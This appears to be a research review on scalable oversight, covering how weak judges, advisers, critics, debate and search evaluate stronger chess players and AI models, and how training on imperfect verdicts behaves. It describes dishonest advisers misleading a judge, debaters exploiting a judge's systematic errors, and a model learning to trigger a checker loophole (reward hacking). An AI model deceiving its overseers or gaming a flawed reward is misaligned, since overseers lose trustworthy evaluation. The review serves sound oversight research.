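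### Using the curves for strategic play

These studies suggest that in a game like chess, a judge will reject more good moves as positions get harder and accept more bad ones as the player gets stronger. Both can happen at once during training, since a stronger player reaches positions that a weaker one never would. A judge tested on the early model's moves could therefore look much more accurate than it will be later.

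The size of the effect is much harder to predict. The slopes differed too much among the four oversight games to predict one from another. In Freeciv, the small model trained on replays recognised far more traps than the frontier models did, although a curve based on general skill would have ranked it last.

A 10% success rate at a 400-point gap does not mean that a chess judge would label 10% of moves correctly. Opponents in the oversight games were trying to deceive the overseer, while a chess player is trying to beat another player. Each oversight game also ended in one win or loss, whereas a chess judge can give thousands of verdicts and many of its random errors can cancel out, as they did when Rybka 3 rated teams stronger than itself.

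Strategic mistakes also vary in size, so whether a judge has accepted a wrong move depends on how much a move must worsen the position before it counts as wrong. A judge that catches every move that loses a rook may miss most moves that worsen the position by half a pawn. Several moves may be equally good, so disagreement between the judge and the player over the best move is weaker evidence of a mistake than disagreement over the answer to an arithmetic problem.

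Chess would allow researchers to measure the judge's accuracy directly. They could keep one judge fixed, give it moves by players of increasing strength, and use a deep engine search to count the good moves it rejects and the mistakes it accepts. Sorting the mistakes by the length of their refutations would then show how much of the decline in accuracy comes from the judge's limited search.

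## Weak judges helped by advisers, critics and search

A judge that cannot evaluate a move on its own may be able to with help. The simplest help is a stronger player's opinion. *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) tested how well chess players use such advice.

### Advice from a stronger player

The researchers recruited 102 players at tournaments in Lebanon and had each evaluate 20 positions from past games. According to a chess engine, the right answer was always one of four: an advantage of 0.7 or 2.4 pawns, for White or for Black. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

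The players evaluated two sets of ten positions, with eight minutes for each set. After each set, they saw an adviser's answers and had four minutes to revise their own. The adviser for one set was an International Master who was rated 2335, higher than any of the players, and got 75% of the positions right. The adviser for the other set was an unrated casual player who got 15% right. About half the players knew which of the two was advising them, and the rest knew only that it was equally likely to be either. The researchers paid each player's tournament fee of about $5. They also drew one of each player's 40 answers at random and gave the player a $10 voucher if it was right.

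| Group | Own answers | After the master's advice | With the best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-rated half | 32.9% | 42.5% | 72.5% |
| Higher-rated half | 41.2% | 50.8% | 72.8% |

The rule in the last column is to follow advice only if the adviser is right more often than you are. The weaker players had more to gain from this rule, but both groups improved by 9.6 points. The weaker group therefore ended 30 points short of what the rule would have given them, and the stronger group 22 points short. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the experiment was too small to rule out that advice slightly narrows the gap between the groups.

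Weaker players lost more because the answers they kept against advice were wrong more often, not because they were more stubborn. When they disagreed with an adviser they knew to be the master, they kept their own answer 46.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the stronger players.

Players who did not know who was advising them showed no sign that they could tell good advice from bad. The adviser gave only a number, with no line of play or reason, so the players had nothing to check. Copying an unidentified adviser would still have been right 45% of the time on average, better than either group did alone. Players who knew their adviser was the casual player mostly ignored the answers, as they should have.

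If a developer knows that a helper is right 75% of the time and the judge 33%, the developer gets the best labels by using the helper's answers alone. The judge improves the labels only if it can recognise some of the helper's mistakes.

### Deferring to the model under supervision

A judge may also take advice from the model it supervises. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. This looked like evidence that conversation lets a weak judge supervise a stronger model. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation: people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

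Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, they get 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79% right. This is better than either would do alone, even though the person never finds a flaw in the model's reasoning. If a stronger model already knows everything the person knows, this strategy does no better than the model alone.

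In a test of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. This pattern is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because hard questions may lead to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear in a second test, where people answered questions about long stories that nobody had time to read, so they could not have known the answers beforehand.

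Recchia and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 106 people answered 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about twenty minutes looking for evidence online. Half of them also had a list of research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer. Their final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Their confidence in the model's answers rose during the research even when the answers were wrong, though it rose more when the answers were right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as confirmation.

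### Advisers who may be lying

Deferring is even riskier if the adviser may want the judge to fail. In *Deception Chess*, Zane (2023) describes an informal game that tested this. Alex, a player rated very roughly 800 to 900, faced a chess program rated perhaps 1200 to 1300. He had three advisers rated around 1500 to 1600, one honest and two secretly trying to make him lose.

Alex won, but afterwards he thought it 70% likely that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The liars had mostly suggested good moves to gain his trust, and the program played so badly that one of them never got a chance to exploit that trust. That adviser also invented a danger to the queen to talk Alex out of a move, but the danger turned out to be real.

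In *Deception Chess*, Alex concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisers, and he found this much easier than thinking of moves himself. But he avoided anything that looked risky. Near the end of the game, the honest adviser recommended a pawn push that would have led to a winning endgame. It looked like a sacrifice, so nobody trusted it, and Alex played something else. A judge who expects deception may therefore reject the good moves whose merits are hardest to see.

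Zane organised only one more game, in which a beginner had one honest adviser and two dishonest ones. The beginner took a rook against the honest adviser's warning, then lost his queen and soon the game. Two games are far too few to show how the outcome depends on the skill gap.

### Debate when the judge sees everything

When an adviser gives reasons, the judge can check them. The most studied arrangement of this kind is debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge.

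In early experiments, debate helped weak judges only modestly. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for both answers to two-choice questions, and weaker models judged. Some questions were about an article that only the debaters could read. Debate helped all but the weakest judge with these, but judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. On questions where the debaters had no extra information, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate than when it answered alone, and the others did slightly better or no better. Three rounds of argument were no more useful than one.

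A chess judge sees the whole board, so judging chess is like judging the second kind of question. The debaters know more about chess than the judge does, but they have no hidden facts to reveal.

### A critic that is free to agree

In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, one debater always had to defend a wrong answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, dropped this requirement. One model solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic, the same model in a separate role, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the same judge also gave verdicts without hearing the critic.

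The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. A program can check the answers to both, and these checks served as the reference standard.

They scored the judges by macro-F1. For the verdict "correct", the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Hits are the right solutions that the judge accepts, false alarms are the wrong ones it accepts, and misses are the right ones it rejects. The score for the verdict "incorrect" uses the same formula, but hits are the wrong solutions that the judge rejects, false alarms are the right ones it rejects, and misses are the wrong ones it accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

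Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 70%, but its F1 scores are 0.82 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. A judge that accepts 60 of the right solutions and rejects 20 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 0.76. Macro-F1 is therefore low for judges that approve nearly everything, even when most solutions are right and plain accuracy is high.

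The table shows how many points of macro-F1 the judges gained with a critic. The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Test | Gain (95% interval) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
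| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings. In the first pairing, the gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, because those instructions improved the judge's performance without the critic.

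Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. Neither condition held in the last two pairings. The critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic's opinion to report.

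Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and they cannot show that both conditions matter, because the two always held or failed together. The pairings without a gain also used less capable models. The first condition could explain the results by itself, since a critic no better than the judge can add little. Testing the second would require pairing a strong critic with a judge that does not check the critic.

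### How far a critic can replace the judge's skill

A judge can benefit from a critic without being able to solve the puzzles itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it gained as much from the critic as the larger Qwen judge did.

Elasky and colleagues also measured what a better judge would have been worth. They replaced the judge in the first pairing with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the solver and critic:

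| Judge | Macro-F1 without critic | Macro-F1 with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 80.5 | 83.7 |

Adding the critic improved the smaller judge's results more than switching to the larger model did. With a critic, the two judges performed almost equally well.

However, in the three pairings where the critic helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. The judge had mostly adopted the critic's verdicts, so a developer could have used those verdicts directly as labels with nearly the same accuracy. As with the chess master's advice, a separate judge is worth having if it can detect when its helper is wrong or dishonest. The critics in this experiment had no incentive to mislead, so the results do not show whether the judges could have detected a dishonest critic.

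Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. With a critic, the three judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them, without rejecting many more right ones. This matters for training because a model rewarded for wrong solutions learns to repeat them. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, at first rejected many right solutions that it could not have found itself. When it saw the critic's opinion along with the bare solution, its acceptance rate rose by 33 percentage points for right solutions and 8.5 points for wrong ones. A chess judge that tends to reject unfamiliar good moves would need this kind of correction.

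Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference. In the three pairings with a gain, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it saw the whole debate or only the opening statements. The researchers also tried replacing the critic with a second model that solved the problem independently and defended its own solution. On the programming problems, this made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge's score and lowered the smaller one's by 5.6 points.

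Newer models score far higher on ARC-AGI-2 than the two solvers in this experiment, which solved just over 60% of the puzzles on their own. When a solver makes few mistakes, a critic of the same strength may also overlook the ones that remain.

In both tests, a critic can also point to concrete evidence, such as an input on which the program fails or an example that contradicts the proposed rule. A chess critic can do the same by naming a reply that wins a piece. But if a Freeciv player founded a city twenty turns too late, the critic has no short way to demonstrate the mistake, so the judge has to evaluate the critic's claim much as it would have evaluated the original decision.

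### Playing the argument out

Debate originally took its logic from board games. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) imagine that AlphaZero recommends a move in Go. Only a player of about the same strength can judge the move by looking at it. But a second copy can play a reply, the first can answer it, and so on until the game ends. Even a novice can then count the score and see who won.

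The judge thus needs to know only the rules and see only one line of play, instead of the tens of thousands that a full proof can require. That line can stand in for the others only if both players always chose their strongest move. If Black overlooked a refutation, White's win is no evidence that the move was good.

Two copies of one program are likely to make the same mistakes, so KataGo playing itself would probably not have exposed its weakness with rings of stones. Playing a game to the end does reveal some other errors. For example, Stockfish misjudged Leela's fortress, but anyone could see that the game ended in a draw.

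Irving and colleagues extend the argument to questions outside games. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below one million, and the judge cannot count them. Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller figures is wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong figure. After about twenty such steps, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which is all the judge has to test.

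With perfect debaters, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations can in theory settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues regard this as an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds that few problems naturally take the form of a game with a winner and a loser.

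Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a judge that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing the six pixels. The judge sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time.

The liar succeeded mostly on a few digits, especially when passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. When the judge saw random pixels instead, its mistakes were spread more widely. An opponent trying to win will look for the judge's systematic errors, so these errors can do more harm in a debate than their ordinary frequency suggests.

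### One misjudged position

If a debate or search stops before the game ends, the judge must evaluate the position reached. A single mistake in that evaluation can reverse the choice of the first move.

Suppose White can sacrifice a knight or play a quiet move, and Black has two replies to each. Values are in centipawns from White's point of view. The judge evaluates three of the four final positions correctly. In the first, it counts the lost knight but overlooks White's attack.

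| White's move | Black's reply | True value | Judge's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | takes the knight | +150 | −100 |
| Sacrifice | declines | +80 | +80 |
| Quiet move | first reply | +30 | +30 |
| Quiet move | second reply | +50 | +50 |

Black will choose the reply with the lower value, so the sacrifice has a true value of +80 and the quiet move +30. White should therefore sacrifice. But under the judge's values the sacrifice is worth −100, so White plays the quiet move.

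Not every mistake matters. If the judge had valued the last position at +300 instead of +50, the quiet move would still be worth +30, because Black would choose the other reply. The same would be true if the judge had overrated the first position. On Black's turn, the search picks the lowest value, so it is especially likely to pick one that is mistakenly low.

Looking further ahead corrects the judge in this example only if White wins the material back within the lines it searches.

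Irving and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for debates that are too short. A debater may claim that nobody can settle the question within, say, a hundred moves, but must then hold out that long to defend the claim. If the opponent wins sooner, the claim was false. Otherwise, the judge at least learns that it has no reliable answer, which is better than trusting a poor evaluation of the final position.

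### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Looking further ahead can make decisions worse, an effect computer scientists call lookahead pathology. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, reported that in an infinite class of games, deeper search makes decisions more and more random unless it reaches the end of the game.

The first examples of pathology were abstract models, so Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, looked for it in a game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly assigned a 1 or 0. The players take turns cutting the board in half, one vertically and the other horizontally, and discarding one half until a single square remains. If it contains a 1, the player who moved last wins. Counting the 1s still on the board is a sensible way to evaluate a position, and it becomes much more accurate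 towards the end. Deeper search usually helped when no more than seven moves remained. As games got longer, it more often lowered the chance of choosing the right move, except when the search reached close to the end of the game.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. White has two moves, one that wins and one that loses. The judge can call a position only "won" or "lost", and it misjudges a random 10% of positions. If it gives both moves the same verdict, it picks one at random.

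- If the judge evaluates the positions directly after White's two moves, it picks the right move 90% of the time.
- If it looks one ply further, it has to evaluate 30 replies to each move. After the winning move, all 30 positions are won for White, but the search reports a win only if the judge gets every one of them right. The chance of that is 0.9^30, or about 4%. After the losing move, where one reply refutes White's play, the search almost always reports a loss. Both moves therefore look lost about 95% of the time, and the judge picks the right one only about 52% of the time.

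The extra ply gave the judge 60 chances to make a mistake instead of two, and a single mistake was enough to hide the win.

### Why chess programs usually gain from depth

Chess programs have gained strength from deeper search for decades, even though a typical position offers about thirty moves. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises the explanation that Nau and others reached in 2010, which is that pathology is worst when there are many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation can take only a few different values. Chess has many moves, but its neighbouring positions have more closely related values than those in the calculation above, and its evaluations can take more values.

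Positions one move apart usually share most of their features, so the judge tends to make similar errors about them. Those shared errors do not change which reply looks best. In Pearl's game, by contrast, the squares in one half of the board carry no information about those in the other. Scoring positions in centipawns also avoids most of the ties that forced the imaginary judge to toss a coin.

Chess games can also end early. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) compared two evaluations in the same game-playing program. Deeper search made play worse when the evaluation recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various depths. In chess, a deeper search finds more checkmates, which need no evaluation.

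Search can provide some information even when the evaluation provides none. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Don Beal and Martin Smith showed in 1994 that chess programs play better with deeper search even when they score the final positions with random numbers. The likely reason is that a side with more legal moves has more numbers to choose from and so tends to find a higher one. The program therefore tends to choose positions where it has many moves and its opponent has few, which is an advantage in chess.

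Deeper search improves play on average, but not everywhere. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, argue that any game both players can win should contain some regions where deeper search leads to worse play. Many chess positions also leave little room for error. In 40% to 50% of the positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed which side Stockfish favoured, although in a nearly equal position a tiny change in evaluation is enough to do this.

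AlphaZero and Leela use a different kind of search, which tries promising moves more often and averages the results. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this method can also get worse with more search, even if its evaluations are perfect. Their proof covers artificial games in which every wrong move loses, with the search set to spread its effort almost evenly over all moves. Their experiments, also in artificial games, suggest that the problem occurs under less extreme conditions too.

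Neighbouring positions are similar, which keeps search from multiplying random errors but also makes systematic errors hard to remove. When all the final evaluations contain the same error, as Stockfish's did in the fortress, the search carries it back to the evaluation of the first move.

Search can best replace judgment when a move's consequences soon become visible. In Freeciv, a new city may need dozens of turns to return the resources used to build it. Each turn allows so many possible orders that a judge could not search nearly that far ahead. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by having bots play each position to the end, which required a working copy of the game and bots good enough to make use of the city.

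## Training a model on a weak judge's verdicts

When Crafty ranked the world champions, its mistakes could not change how they had played, and many of them cancelled out over thousands of moves. A model in training, however, moves towards whatever its judge rewards, so a mistaken verdict affects both what the model does next and what the judge has to evaluate next. The same error rate can be nearly harmless or ruin the model, depending on which verdicts are wrong.

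### Random errors in comparisons

Suppose a labeler compares two moves and is right with probability p, independently each time. Count a label for the better move as +1 and a label for the worse move as −1. Then

average signal = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

A perfect labeler gives a signal of 1, a labeler that is right 70% of the time gives 0.4, and a coin toss gives 0. As long as the labeler is right more than half the time, the average label still favours the better move, and more labels can make up for the weaker signal. The number of labels needed rises steeply as accuracy falls towards 50%. A labeler that is right 60% of the time needs about 4.6 times as many labels as one that is right 70% of the time to identify the better of two moves with the same confidence.

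The formula applies separately to each class of positions. On Freeciv trap pairs, GPT-6-astra was right about 34% of the time, which gives a signal of 2 × 0.34 − 1 = −0.32. On ordinary pairs it was right 82% of the time, for a signal of +0.64. With 26% traps, the average over all pairs is about +0.39, so a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the labeler was useful. But a model that can recognise the trap positions will learn the wrong preference for them, as the small Freeciv judge trained on GPT-5.6-sol's preferences did, and more labels will strengthen that preference.

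### Accepting or rejecting single answers

Many judges evaluate one answer at a time, and training rewards the answers they accept. A right answer earns the reward with a probability equal to the judge's true positive rate. A wrong answer earns it with a probability of 1 minus the true negative rate. Right answers therefore earn more on average only if

true positive rate + true negative rate > 1

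Youden's index is the share of right answers a judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. It plays the same role here as 2p − 1 does for comparisons, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1. Zhou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge a weak model and a strong one. If it accepts 95% of right answers from each, its index is 0.63 for the weak model and 0.12 for the strong one. A judge's signal could therefore shrink to about a fifth as the model in training improves, even if the judge doesn't change.

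Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what the index means for a common training method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training strengthens or weakens each answer according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the judge accepts a certain share of answers regardless of quality, the group's average reward rises, and subtracting that average removes the effect. The difference between the expected rewards for right and wrong answers remains, and this is Youden's index. The analysis predicts that a model will improve if the index is positive, drift if it is zero and get steadily worse if it is negative. A low positive index should only slow the improvement. This assumes that the model sometimes finds a right answer, because training can only reward answers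 the model produces.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a language model with three billion parameters on 10,239 programming problems. They ran each program against real tests, then randomly flipped the results at rates they chose. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Youden's index | Problems solved after training |
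|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 80% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 30% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 40% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Training on the verdicts of a judge only slightly worse than chance destroyed almost all of the model's ability. The two judges with an index of 0.3 had slightly different effects, and rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding rewards from right ones.

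The models trained with noisy judges had not caught up with the others when training ended, so their eventually doing so is still only a prediction. The researchers' analysis gives a reason to doubt it in ordinary practice, where a penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point. The model then settles where the judge's signal and the penalty balance, so a weaker signal means lower final performance.

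Moderate random noise in the verdicts can do surprisingly little damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks and inverted all the test results for some groups of answers. With 20% of groups inverted, the model scored within one percentage point of a model trained on correct results. With 30% inverted, it scored about two points lower, and with 40% it scored substantially lower. The margin of error is wide enough that the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

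The arrangement of the errors mattered too. Inverting the results of 10% of individual answers lowered the model's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, whereas inverting 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. When a whole group is inverted, its answers stay in a consistent but reversed order, so the more frequent correct groups cancel out the occasional reversed ones. Inverting a single answer mixes right and wrong answers within the group.

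Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter judge, both well above the untrained model's 0.487. Each result comes from a single training run, and the two judges differ in both the number and kind of mistakes they make.

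### Errors that recur

In most of these experiments, the researchers drew new random errors each time the model saw a problem. But many of a weak chess judge's errors are systematic and recur whenever the same type of sacrifice appears.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty judges and checking programs and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, while the worst results come from false acceptances that the model can learn to trigger. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". After training, the model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% when the checker worked correctly. When the same kind of loophole worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it,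 because it gained too little from writing a trigger word.

Whether a model finds a loophole also depends on how often it produces the trigger by chance at the start of training, since it cannot learn to use a trigger it never produces. A chess player trained by a judge that counts material would not have this difficulty, because every game offers chances to take pawns. It would learn to take them even when doing so opens its king to attack, and it would increasingly reach positions where the material count is misleading.

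Errors of this kind can explain a result that seems to contradict the rule that p need only exceed 0.5. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which judges that were right 81% of the time or less made the model worse than before training, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. A judge with an average accuracy of 81% can still be wrong most of the time on one class of answers, and training will teach the model to give those answers if they earn high rewards. Both figures depend on the task and the model, so neither is a general threshold.

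Random errors can also do harm. In another study in the review, a Qwen model still learned nearly as much mathematics when 40% of the problems had inverted rewards, but a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%. The formula predicts only slower progress at that rate. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the evidence that models tolerate random errors is narrower than the number of studies suggests.

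Some Qwen models also improve when the rewards contain no information. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on 500 mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one possibility is that the model had already seen many of the problems. A rise in a model's test score is therefore weak evidence that its judge was any good, unless a copy trained on random verdicts does clearly worse.

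### Weak supervisors and chess puzzles

The best-known chess experiment on this question is in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published in December 2023 by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. The paper tested whether a strong model trained on a weak model's answers merely copies the weak model or surpasses it. The weak model predicted the best move instead of comparing two moves, and the strong model learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

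All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing in its first training as the smallest. The puzzles came from Lichess, and each appeared as the list of moves that had led to the position. The experiment had three steps:

- The researchers trained a small model, the supervisor, on 50,000 puzzles with the correct first move.
- The supervisor then chose a move in another 50,000 puzzles, and a larger model, the student, learned from those choices, right or wrong.
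- For comparison, the researchers trained a copy of the larger model on correct moves. Its score on 5,000 new puzzles was the ceiling.

They measured success by the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closed:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles and the ceiling is 60%, a student that solves 42% has recovered 40% of the gap.

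In chess, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. When supervisor and student were close in size, the student could recover more than 40%. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share. The results were more encouraging on language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, where larger students recovered a larger share, often more than half.

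Some large students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. These models had seen many chess games in pretraining, all between players rated at least 1800, and could already solve some puzzles. A student that outperforms its supervisor has therefore not necessarily benefited from the supervision.

A chain of models recovered a larger share than a single large step, especially for the largest students. The researchers had the smallest model supervise a slightly larger one, which supervised a third, which supervised the largest, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step. A chain also does better under Engels and colleagues' formula for supervision in several steps when small steps succeed much more often than large ones. A chain helped only slightly on the language tasks, where large steps already worked fairly well.

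### How a student can surpass its supervisor

A student that fitted its labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake and recover none of the gap. It can do better only if the correct moves are easier for it to learn than the mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less often, and that in the language tasks agreement fell most where the supervisor was wrong. The right answers were familiar from what the students had already learned, while many of the supervisor's mistakes fitted no pattern they could recognise. In further tests, students surpassed their supervisors by more when the errors were hard to imitate.

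Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that something similar can happen in simple mathematical models, where a student can learn the easy features of a task from its teacher and rely on its own earlier training for harder features that the teacher cannot represent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise suggests complementary knowledge as the explanation, which would allow a student with 60% accuracy and a teacher with 70% accuracy to produce a model with 75% accuracy.

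If this explanation is right, mistakes that come from a simple rule such as "prefer the side with more material" are among those the student is most likely to copy, because the rule is very easy to imitate and the student probably knows it already. The student also needs a source of knowledge to correct the judge's other mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that their students had seen human-level performance in their initial training, and that superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out.

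### Later weak-to-strong experiments

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) returned to the Lichess puzzles with newer models and tried to discard the supervisor's mistakes before training the students. Using puzzles with known answers, they trained a small network to predict whether the supervisor's move was right from its internal activity. They kept only the labels this network rated highest. About 95% of those labels were right, although the supervisor, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, solved only 6.9% of puzzles. The table shows how many puzzles the students solved after learning from the same number of examples.

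| Student (parameters) | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 22.1% | 25.4% | 23.0% |
| 4 billion | 27.0% | 35.4% | 36.3% |
| 8 billion | 33.7% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| 14 billion | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Even students trained on the unfiltered labels were several times as accurate as the supervisor. This is consistent with the condition that p must exceed 0.5, because that condition applies to a choice between two moves. With thirty legal moves and the mistakes scattered among them, the right move only has to be more common in the labels than any single wrong one.

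Two of the filtered students also did clearly better than those trained on correct answers. Most of that advantage came from the choice of puzzles. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the largest student solved 43.6%, almost the same as with the supervisor's moves. The filter favoured easier puzzles, which helped the smaller students but does not explain the larger students' gains.

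Passing labels along a chain of models again helped, but it helped more when the labels were filtered at each step to remove mistakes. With filtering, the largest student solved 48.2% of the puzzles when trained through the chain, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model. Without filtering, the chain raised its score only from 38.1% to 39.1%.

The filter worked less well with another family of models, OLMo 2. Its supervisor solved 28.5% of the puzzles, far more than the Qwen supervisor, but the largest student reached only 41.5% when trained on filtered labels, compared with 54.5% when trained on correct answers. Training the filter also requires positions with known answers. Chess has millions of these, but in a field without any, developers would have to train the filter on a related task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the filter worked on new sets of questions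 in the same format but much less well when the type of task changed.

Recent progress has also come from AI systems that search for better methods themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, used preferences between chatbot answers instead of chess puzzles. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Within five days, nine AI agents working in parallel found a method that recovered 97%. Another of the agents' best methods produced no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on a much larger model. The agents could also check the score of their predictions as often as they liked, which a developer couldn't do if nobody knew the right answers.

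### Picking the best of many candidates

A developer can also use a judge without training anything. In best-of-N selection, the model produces N candidates and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. This is a simple example of what happens when a process searches for high scores.

Measure both the judge's scores and the true quality of the candidates in standard deviations from their averages. If the two are jointly normally distributed with correlation ρ, then

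quality = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where the noise is independent of the score. Choosing the highest score tells us nothing about the noise, so the noise in the chosen candidate averages zero. The expected quality of that candidate is therefore ρ times its expected score. A perfect judge would gain the whole of that amount, so an imperfect one gains a fraction ρ of the ideal. With 100 candidates, a perfect judge picks one that is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than typical, and a judge with a correlation of 0.5 picks one that is 1.25 better.

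Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, use this result to calculate how many extra candidates a weak judge needs. When N is very large, a judge with correlation ρ needs about N^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a perfect judge with N. The formula overestimates the number needed at ordinary values of N. For example, it gives 256 candidates for a judge with a correlation of 0.5 to match a perfect judge with four, but the judge needs only about 32.

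In this model, more candidates always help, even if the judge is poor. That result depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme errors are so rare that a very high score almost always reflects some real quality. If the judge's errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are uncommon but not extremely rare, the highest score among many candidates will usually be due to a huge error.

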